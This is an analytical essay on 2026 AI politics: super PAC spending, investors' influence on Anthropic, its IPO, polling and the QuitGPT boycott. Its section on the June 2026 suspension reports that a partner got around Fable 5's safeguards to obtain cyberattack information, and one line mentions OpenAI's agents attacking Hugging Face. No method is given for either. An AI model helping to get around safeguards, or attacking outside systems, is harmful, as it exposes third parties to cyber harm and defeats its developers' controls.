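Suppose forecasters expected Republicans with and without AI money to get 52%, but those with it averaged 47% and those without it averaged 46%. The first group fell 5 points short of the forecast and the second fell 6 points short, so the calculation gives a gain of one point from the money, even though every backed candidate might have lost. Subtracting one shortfall from the other removes the national swing, as long as it affected both groups equally.

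The calculation can easily mislead because super PACs don't choose candidates at random. Graham received her money when her seat already looked in danger. If private polls showed her support collapsing before the public forecasts did, she would finish further below her forecast than similar Republicans, and the advertisements would seem to have hurt her. A group that preferred candidates who were already rising would get undeserved credit for their gains. The researcher would also have to subtract the effect of opposing spending, which exceeded Leading the Future's in the Bores race.

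The best way to measure the effect of election advertising is an experiment. A super PAC with many similar districts to choose from could randomly choose which ones receive its advertisements, then compare the results. It would need a lot of districts to detect a change of a percentage point or two, and most campaigns wouldn't want chance to decide whether a promising candidate gets support. The super PAC could more easily randomise mailings among voters within one district, but that would measure only the mailings' effect.

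To measure influence on policy, a researcher would compare how members of Congress voted on AI, and which bills they sponsored, before and after receiving campaign help, with the record of similar members who received none. This would still miss the effect on members whom nobody targeted. If the Bores campaign frightened 50 legislators into silence, the researcher would count all 50 as uninfluenced because they had received no AI money.

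Fairshake's record in 2024, the best-known argument for this kind of spending, is just as weak as evidence that the money won races. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races that year and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000. That is 85%, the same rate that Leading the Future had reached in November. Fairshake spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who lost in a year when Republicans did well. Brown won a Senate seat in 2026, when Democrats did well, partly by campaigning on voters' worries about data centres. This suggests that the national mood mattered a lot in both years.

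Fairshake probably had more influence through fear. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, said early in 2026 that politicians in both parties feared a repeat of its campaign. A politician who believes Fairshake beat Brown may behave as its donors want even if the belief is false. That influence would be an excellent return on the money, but it lasts only as long as politicians believe such spending can defeat them, and the AI networks' record in 2026 gives them less reason to believe it.

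### What the spending means for the lobbying case

Amodei's case for staying in the market assumes that a successful company can help win binding rules. A company's wealth should help in elections, but its opponents are wealthy too. Carson said that Leading the Future had forced him and his colleagues to respond. By June there was also Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers. Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028. If the two sides keep matching each other's spending, much of it may cancel out.

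A stalemate helps opponents of regulation more than supporters, because existing policy is easier to protect than to change. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that any AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. But Public First has public opinion on its side, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expected members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money. If he is right, the safety side doesn't need to outspend the industry, and its biggest donors may matter less than they think.

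Campaign money can also turn a company's safety warnings into a partisan issue. Anthropic gave to Public First Action, the main rival of a group whose position on AI resembles the White House's. The Wall Street Journal said in July that the second gift could revive the company's feud with the administration, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Public First tries to avoid this problem by supporting both parties, but the Democrats it backed did better in November than the Republicans. Most of the allies it helped elect are therefore Democrats, and a bill will also need Republican votes.

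Democrats are not reliable allies for a frontier developer either. Jon Ossoff, who easily kept his Senate seat in Georgia, attacked tech titans who build bunkers and warn that the AI they are creating could cause human extinction. That criticism fits a safety-focused developer much better than one that dismisses the danger. Anthropic might answer that it is paying for more scrutiny of itself, but its $40 million gift is only about five hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so voters who already suspect the company of buying favourable rules are unlikely to see it as a sacrifice.

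## What investors' politics say about a developer's safety claims

In October 2025 Jack Clark, who then led policy at Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a written version of a talk. He described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups.

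The argument soon moved from Clark's essay to the politics of the people who liked it. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and criticised unnamed laboratories that disregarded safety, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" and said that was all anyone needed to know. Elon Musk wrote "Indeed." His company xAI was probably one of the laboratories Hoffman meant.

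Everyone in the quarrel had a financial or political interest in it. Clark's shares in Anthropic were worth about $20 billion at the November 2026 offering price, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Sacks had co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and raised money for Trump's 2024 campaign. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, though his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. Hoffman was a major Democratic donor who had helped pay for a lawsuit against Trump by the writer E. Jean Carroll. He was also a director of Microsoft, which owned a large part of OpenAI and also backed Anthropic a month after the quarrel. Musk had been Trump's largest donor in 2024.

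Sacks had better arguments than the one about Hoffman. In May 2025 he said on a podcast that losing control of AI and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence. When Amodei published his essay in November 2026, Freedom Bunker quoted Sacks asking whether Amodei was unaware of what his own lobbyists had been pushing for. It is fair to ask for evidence and to compare a company's words with its lobbying, and the leaked draft bill gave some support to the complaint about lobbying.

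Sacks also claimed in October 2025 that Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy". He exaggerated considerably, given how late Anthropic came to support the New York and California laws. Anyone can check this without knowing whom Hoffman supports.

404 Media made a similar mistake from the opposite direction. Its reporter thought many of the industry's critics would agree with Sacks that warnings like Clark's serve the companies that make them, but found the argument less compelling because it came from Sacks and Musk. Sacks and Musk may well be hypocrites, but that has no bearing on whether their argument is sound.

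Amodei answered Sacks's charge of partisanship with a long statement. He pointed out that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, that he had attended an energy summit with the president, and that several studies had not found Claude unusually biased. He added that the company had supported SB 53 only after legislators exempted all but the largest developers. The reply is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to keep the government happy would have published much the same thing.

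### Partisan charges from both directions

People who call Anthropic a partisan project often point to its employees and backers. In an opinion column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) named two former Biden officials who had joined Anthropic, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly. He also named early investors with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and many of whose members worried early about AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, led a much larger round in 2022.

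Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration prove little about its politics, because in 2025 any company that wanted staff with recent government experience of AI had to recruit mostly from that administration. Anthropic also appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in February 2026. A company that recruits from both parties is probably looking for political access. Staff donations to Democrats also reveal little, because Bay Area technology workers mostly give to Democrats, including those at companies that lobby against AI rules.

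The early investors are more informative, but they count against Wilcox's argument. Tallinn had paid for research on human extinction for years before he backed Anthropic. If people who were frightened of AI chose to fund the company, its founders probably shared some of that fear. Wilcox claims both that a strange ideology grips Anthropic and that the company exaggerates the danger to hobble competitors. Both could be partly true, but the more firmly the founders believe the ideology, the less likely their warnings are just a sales technique.

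Critics of the industry could make the same kind of argument about investors on the right. In a 2023 manifesto, Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the ideas he thought people had used to demoralise society. He and Ben Horowitz backed Trump in 2024 and later became two of the largest donors to Leading the Future. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was among the first investors in Safe Superintelligence. A cynic might conclude that the company's devotion to safety must be a slogan, since men who scoff at the danger funded the company.

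But venture capital firms buy minority stakes in many companies because they expect some of them to become very valuable. Sutskever's scientific reputation is enough to explain this investment, whatever Andreessen thinks of his fears.

Investors with opposite politics also own parts of the same companies. Founders Fund, the firm of the Republican donor Peter Thiel, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Mathews (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that the company had more than 270 investors by March. Among that many, anyone can find a few whose politics fit what they already believe about the company.

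### How much to infer from a backer

People draw three conclusions from an investor's politics. They may treat those politics as a sign of the founders' motives, because founders and investors choose each other and a sincere company might attract different backers from a cynical one. They may expect the investor to pressure the company, whatever its founders believe. Or they may reject the company's claims without examining them.

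When judging a developer's safety claim, it is reasonable to consider its motives and the pressure on it, though the evidence about these is often thin. Rejecting the claim on those grounds without examining it is a fallacy, because who owns shares in a developer doesn't affect whether its model can help somebody make a biological weapon.

A company's interests matter more when outsiders have to take its word for something. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm that it had planned to start training its next model in November, so it is fair to ask what the company gains by saying so. A company's interests hardly matter when independent testers can repeat its results.

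Some invented numbers show how little an investor's politics may reveal about motives. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer is sincere or insincere about safety. Suppose also that a particular investor, known for opposing regulation, would back a sincere developer with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.7. After learning that he has invested, the observer should put the probability of sincerity at

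(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 46%

The news lowers the estimate by only four percentage points, because this investor would probably have backed the company either way.

If 30% of sincere developers but only 5% of insincere ones would refuse a valuable contract on principle, a refusal raises the probability that the developer is sincere from 50% to 0.15 / 0.175, or about 86%. For an observer who also knows about the investor, the probability is about 84%, assuming the investor and the refusal are independent once we know whether the developer is sincere.

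| What the observer knows | Chance of the evidence if sincere, divided by the chance if insincere | Probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 50% |
| The investor backed the developer | 0.86 | 46% |
| The developer made the refusal | 6 | 86% |
| Both | 5.1 | 84% |
| Both, if 15% of insincere developers would refuse | 1.7 | 63% |

About a dozen such investors would offset one refusal as evidence, but only if each had decided independently. Investors tend to follow one another into fashionable companies, so a dozen of them may count as only two or three pieces of evidence.

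The last row shows that the refusal deserves some scepticism too. If turning down a contract brings a company good publicity and new customers, more insincere companies will do it, and refusing becomes weaker evidence of sincerity. The observer should therefore spend more effort finding out what the company lost by refusing than reading the investor's posts.

### Investors in the Pentagon dispute

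Even if an investor's politics reveal little about the founders, the investor might still change what the company does. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits on military use was a good test of this, because the government's retaliation threatened the investors' money. Mathews spoke to six Anthropic investors and found them divided.

J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the limits but thought Anthropic had to be realistic about America's adversaries, who face far fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company. Alberto Emprin, who runs an Italian investment firm, wrote that Amodei had become a kind of champion of ethics. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help the company overall, and that Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

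Six people are a small sample of the investors, and one of them had recently sold his stake. They also had much less influence than Amazon. Mathews, citing Semafor, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up. Mathews also reports that Jassy met Amodei, and that the investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to look for a solution.

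Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight* that Amodei then apologised for the tone of a leaked memo criticising Sam Altman and said he still hoped to settle the dispute. Investors may have encouraged him to apologise, though he had plenty of other reasons. Anthropic kept both limits and sued the government, so any pressure from investors to give up the limits failed.

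In another example, Anthropic publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws even though Amazon and Google, which owned large stakes in the company, reportedly lobbied for it.

### What large investors can threaten

Amazon and Google couldn't force the issue by voting because all their shares are non-voting, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports. Amazon would have owned 23.8% of Anthropic after the November listing, rather than 14.7%, if it had waived a limit on its ownership and converted all the notes it bought in earlier rounds, but the extra shares wouldn't have carried votes either.

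Investors can also promise or withhold money. Amazon has committed up to $20 billion more and Google up to $30 billion, of which Google paid $10 billion alongside the listing, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107 billion in November, so it could manage without the rest of either commitment.

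Computing power is harder to replace. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, and owes $69.8 billion of that within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. A supplier that became slow or difficult could do a lot of damage even without voting rights. The suppliers earn more when Anthropic trains and sells more, whichever party their executives prefer, so their commercial interests are a better guide than their politics to the pressure they might apply.

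### The June 2026 suspension

Talking to the government may be the most damaging thing an investor is known to have done to Anthropic. Early in June 2026, the company released Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

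Jassy told the Treasury Secretary that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about cyberattacks, the Wall Street Journal reported. *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026) treats this as the cause of the order. Reuters' source described Jassy only as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns that week (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, Arab News, 2026). Amazon would neither confirm nor deny this, saying only that governments often ask it about security. CNN later identified Amazon as the "trusted partner" that had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

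Jassy's warning is hard to explain as an attempt to make money from Anthropic, because Amazon stood to lose on one of its most valuable investments. But Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, supplies the government and develops competing models. It may have been worried about security, its own standing in Washington, or both. None of the accounts gives party politics as the reason.

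Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the danger was slight. The company said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. It added that outside testers, the American and British governments and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general way past them. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the problem down, but outsiders can check its comparison with other models.

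Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, so it is somewhat ironic that it objected when one did. It replied that it wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law, and that it had received a letter without details and only verbal evidence of the problem. This is a good objection to the procedure, but not to an investor reporting a possible flaw, which a safety-focused company should hope its partners will do.

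The government eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on both models on 30 June. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Tom Brown, a co-founder, reportedly took over the negotiations from Amodei. The order applied only to Anthropic, but OpenAI also agreed, at the administration's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

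Anthropic changed its conduct within three weeks, after an investor had apparently helped persuade the government to act. With the same access to Fable 5 and to the Treasury Secretary, a cloud provider that owned no shares in Anthropic could have done this too.

### Selling shares while warning of catastrophe

The November listing gave Anthropic many more shareholders but little new oversight. The founders kept their majority of the votes through a single special share, and each founder has an equal say in how to use it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects most of the board. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports.

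In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Investors paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 that the company had proposed. Either they accepted that Anthropic might sacrifice profit for safety, or they didn't expect it to sacrifice much. The second explanation fits Mowshowitz's view that the prospectus made Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that the trust still looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

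Under Delaware law, investors who together own $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation have an unusual right to sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. They could use this to argue that Anthropic was neglecting safety or neglecting their financial interests. They would probably lose, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it, but even a failed lawsuit can be a nuisance.

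The new pressure may come mostly from inside the company. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, and everyone can now see from the daily closing share price how much money a decision has cost them. According to WGCU, the founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering for about $1.9 billion. They kept well over 95% of their holdings and have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge weakens the claim that they warn about AI to enrich themselves, though they may still want to have as much as possible to give away.

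Senators from both parties challenged the sale. On 5 October Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that the product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) describes his letter, in which he cited Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk and Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Moreno wanted to hear less about catastrophe and more about how AI could defend the country.

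Moreno won his seat in 2024 by beating Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had opposed, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors. His question is a good one regardless of who helped to elect him. Anthropic's defenders can give their usual answer, that the world is safer with the company in it. A company selling shares also has to tell buyers about serious risks, so if Anthropic thinks its product might cause a catastrophe, it can't leave that out of the prospectus to avoid causing panic.

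Three weeks later, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, put much the same contradiction to Amodei but drew the opposite lesson. She argued that so much public money would "catapult" the technology forward while its safety was still in dispute, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding'*. She asked him ten questions and wanted answers by 3 November. On the eve of trading, she was still accusing the company of failing to answer for the threat to people's retirement savings, and she called on Congress to put safeguards on advanced AI, Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* reports.

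Warren's argument about speed deserves more attention than Moreno's about panic. Anthropic already had plenty of cash, but its computing bills are very large, and an extra $107 billion will help to pay for bigger models. That conflicts with its chief executive's wish for the industry to slow down, unless he gets the law he is asking for. Anthropic's supporters cannot easily attribute Warren's criticism to hostility towards one company. A year earlier she had accused OpenAI of entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to rescue it, according to FedScoop's *Warren wants Trump White House to promise it won’t bail out OpenAI*.

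Warren also objected that many people would have no choice about investing. In a letter described in Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026), she argued that index providers had shortened their waiting periods for new companies this year, so funds that track an index have to buy Anthropic soon after its listing, even if the price is too high. The research firm Intropic estimated that such funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Millions of Republicans and Democrats will therefore own a little of Anthropic through their pensions, often without knowing it, so their politics will not be evidence of whether its founders are sincere.

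## How the public has responded: polls, boycotts and downloads

Many Americans barely know Anthropic, the company at the centre of this argument. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Anthropic's Claude. People answering poll questions about Anthropic are therefore often judging a company they hadn't heard of before. They have had longer to form a view of AI in general, and that view worsened during 2026.

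### Worry about AI and distrust of its makers

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, just after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent AI from seriously harming society. By 55% to 13%, respondents thought slowing AI development would be good. Asked to choose, 73% cared more about developing AI safely and 23% about staying ahead of the rest of the world. The margin of error was three percentage points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to PauseAI's.

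Respondents gave these answers after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher had resigned in alarm. Of those polled, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The companies' warnings and the accidents may each have added to the public's worry, but their effects can't be separated using one poll.

In the same poll, only 39% of Americans called AI's effect on society negative, fewer than the three-quarters figure might suggest. Another 11% called it positive, and half weren't sure or didn't answer. The negative share was up from 36% in August, but both polls had margins of error of three points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

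Pollsters get very different results depending on the answers they offer. Gallup (2026) offered a middle option, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and just over half of people chose it. An NBC News poll described in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) asked whether the risks outweigh the benefits, and few people avoided taking a side. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked about the next ten years. NBC's exit poll on 3 November, reported by NDTV Profit, asked whether AI would do society more harm or more good.

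| Poll, 2026 | Subject | Mostly harmful | Mostly good | Equal, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March; 1,330 adult citizens | AI's effect on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March; 1,000 registered voters, ±3.1 | Risks against benefits | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Gallup | Harm against good | 39% | At most 9% | At least 52% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June; 1,690 adults, ±2.8 | AI companies' harm against good | 37% | 27% | 37% |
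| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September; 1,277 adults, ±3 | AI's effect on society | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| NBC exit poll, November; voters | Harm against help | About 67% | At most a third | Unclear |

Opinion probably did harden before the election, but the table doesn't show a rise from 42% to 67%, because those figures come from different questions. Gallup has asked the same question over several years, and the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

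In the exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Three-quarters would oppose one in their own community. Random error should be small, since NBC expected to question more than 75,000 voters, at over 450 polling places in 15 states and by phone and online, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). But people are not very good at knowing why they voted as they did. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted Republican. People also dislike data centres because of electricity prices and noise, and they can object to both without having any view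 about whether AI might kill everyone.

Verasight asked more directly about the companies' motives. It reminded people that AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry and asked which description of the proposals came closest to their view. In response, 43% said the proposals were primarily designed to benefit the companies by favouring established players and blocking competition. Only 9% said they were primarily designed to protect the public, 15% said both motives counted equally, and 33% weren't sure. The first answer spelled out the regulatory capture argument, which may have attracted some people who had never thought of it. But the answer about protecting the public also included an explanation, and few people chose it.

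The same respondents supported the rules themselves: 89% favored making companies publish their safety test results, 89% favored independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and about 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. Anthropic proposed something close to all three that month. Most people seem to agree with Anthropic about what the law should require, but suspect that the industry is asking for it for the wrong reasons. That suspicion hurts a company's efforts to show that it is sincere more than its efforts to pass a law.

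### Anthropic and OpenAI by party

Republicans have become friendlier to AI than Democrats. In NBC's March poll, 33% of Republicans viewed AI positively and 33% negatively, compared with 20% and 56% of Democrats. The two parties disagree much less about regulation. Annenberg found that most Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little.

The best-known source on individual companies is the annual Axios Harris ranking of the reputations of America's 100 most visible companies. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th. In 2024 OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Anthropic's gap was one point, even though conservatives accuse it of being a Democratic project and Trump had called it a "Radical Left AI company".

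That conclusion needs two large qualifications. The Harris Poll (2026) explains that it collected the ratings between 13 February and 3 March, so most of them probably came in before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic on 27 February. Each company also got only about 325 ratings. If Democrats and Republicans supplied 130 each, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points (both guesses), the margin of error on a company's partisan gap would be

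1.96 × 20 × √(1/130 + 1/130) ≈ 5 points

OpenAI's gap of 12 points is too big to be due to chance, but Anthropic's true gap could be zero or five points. Only people who said they were familiar with a company rated it. For Anthropic, that leaves out roughly half the country, probably the half least interested in AI.

Partisanship was very visible in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), an online survey of 1,541 registered voters conducted from 8 to 12 March, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. The pollsters told respondents that Anthropic limited military uses of its technology to prevent misuse, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth thought AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. Voters sided with Anthropic by 47% to 31%, and 21% weren't sure.

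| | With Anthropic | With Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |
| Military families | 44% | 35% |

Change Research describes this as support across party lines, but Republicans opposed Anthropic by more than four to one. The result doesn't contradict the Harris ranking, because Harris asked people to rate a company they knew, while Change Research asked them to choose between a company and a member of Trump's cabinet. Many will have chosen the politician they like and adopted his opinion of Anthropic. When the pollsters asked about military use in general, without naming either side, 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise, and 17% thought the military should be able to use any important American technology even if the company objected.

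### The QuitGPT boycott

In January 2026, public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc., according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. (Their gifts to Leading the Future were separate.) A loose group of activists responded with the QuitGPT campaign, which asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The activists soon added a second complaint, that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The agency used the tool to screen job applicants' résumés, not to screen migrants.

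Celebrities, especially the actor Mark Ruffalo, helped spread the campaign. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports that Brockman told Wired he had given the money to support the wider industry and that he was on "Team Humanity".

The organisers first claimed just over 17,000 pledges from people who had cancelled or promised to. Later in February they claimed 700,000. *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide, 2026) noted that nobody had independently verified that number. By early March they claimed that 2.5 million people had taken some action and 1.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions. Making a pledge on a website is easy, and people who make one may forget about it or change their minds.

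*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) estimates that ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and roughly 50 million paying subscribers. If 1.5 million subscribers did leave, as the organisers claimed, it would cost OpenAI $30 million a month at $20 each, or $360 million over a year. OpenAI would lose 3% of its subscribers but only 1.2% of the $30 billion or so it hoped to earn in 2026, because much of its income comes from elsewhere. Alberto assumed far fewer paying customers would leave and called the boycott a rounding error. Even on the organisers' numbers, the boycott was an annoyance for OpenAI, though its investors might notice it.

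The campaign changed on 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon in Anthropic's place. The next day, a Saturday, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from the day before, according to the app analytics company Sensor Tower (2026). New downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also using Sensor Tower's data, reported that one-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775%. Claude, which ranked 131st in that store at the end of January, became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States that Saturday and the most downloaded across all phones by Monday.

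The percentages sound dramatic partly because few people delete an app on any given day. If one user in 10,000 normally does, about four in 10,000 did on that Saturday. App store rankings have a similar weakness, since they mostly reflect recent downloads rather than how many people use an app. ChatGPT had been at the top for years, so most people who wanted it already had it.

From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls of ChatGPT averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. The only later figures are third-hand, from Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026), which cites Sensor Tower data that The Verge had spotted. Uninstalls in March were about five times those of March 2025 (up 413%), and in April they were a little over twice those of the previous April (up 132%). If the number of people with the app had doubled in a year, uninstalls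 would have doubled without any boycott, so the effect may have nearly disappeared by April.

Surveys from the summer show that Claude was still not a mass-market product after the spring's excitement. In Verasight's June poll, 9% of people who knew of any AI tool had used Claude in the past month, against 45% for ChatGPT. YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) reported in August that 6.1% of recent users of generative AI preferred Claude to every other tool and 33.7% preferred ChatGPT. Claude had grown, but ChatGPT was already losing ground to several competitors before the end of February, and Gemini and Grok took much of what it lost. By Alberto's figures, ChatGPT's share of the US market for mobile chatbot apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, before the boycott could have had much effect.

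### Why people switched

An app store records that somebody deleted ChatGPT but not why. That weekend, a user might have left because of the Brockmans' donation, the immigration agency, or the Pentagon contract. Others may have admired Anthropic's refusal, or wanted to annoy a president who had just attacked the company. Many more had probably never heard of Claude before the news coverage and were curious. Tom's Guide also described many users who had tired of ChatGPT itself, which they found long-winded and preachy, and who would have welcomed any reason to try something else.

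The timing gives a little evidence about the donation's separate effect. The donation had been public since January and the boycott had been running for weeks, so Sensor Tower's 30-day baseline already included some anger about the donation. Uninstalls tripled only after the contract, so the donation on its own had a much smaller effect than the events of 27 February. But it may have prepared people to react. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* found people on social media citing Brockman's donation among their reasons for leaving after the contract, and by then the campaign had spent a month telling people how to leave and what to use instead.

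Claude's jump to first place suggests that Anthropic's refusal, or at least the publicity it brought, also attracted people, since anyone who was only angry with OpenAI could have switched to Gemini, which more people knew. But users on social media were urging one another to switch to Claude in particular, which weakens this evidence. Many of the people who downloaded Claude may also have kept ChatGPT, since by Alberto's account one chatbot user in five had more than one app installed.

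Surveying a random sample of people soon after they left could have roughly measured these motives, which app data alone can't do, however long a period it covers. None of the motives required believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so a person could support Anthropic's refusal and still think Amodei's talk of extinction was nonsense.

### Liking, using and believing

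The figures for the two companies show how far reputation, downloads and public trust can diverge, though commentators often treat them as one thing.

| Measure, 2026 | Anthropic or Claude | OpenAI or ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation rank among 100 visible companies, February–March | 15th | 68th |
| Used in the past 30 days, June | 9% | 45% |
| Preferred tool of recent AI users, August | 6.1% | 33.7% |
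| Trusted more than the government to judge a model's safety, June | 14% | Not asked |

Anthropic had a much better reputation than OpenAI, but OpenAI had about five times as many users. Name recognition explains only part of that gap, since about 17% of people who had heard of Claude had used it in the past month, compared with 48% of those who had heard of ChatGPT. People use what came with their phone or their job, what their friends use, and what is free.

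People who use AI don't necessarily approve of it either. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures, heavy users were less pessimistic about AI than people who never used it, but more of them still expected it to have a negative effect on the country (34%) than a positive one (23%). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened.

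These polls hardly measure whether people believe Anthropic's warnings, which is the outcome that matters most to its strategy. The 14% in the table comes from a question about who should judge whether "the model" was safe, apparently the one the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw six days before the survey began. Thirty percent trusted the government more, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Some of those who chose the government may have believed all of Anthropic's warnings, since Anthropic itself argues that companies shouldn't have the last word on whether their models are safe.

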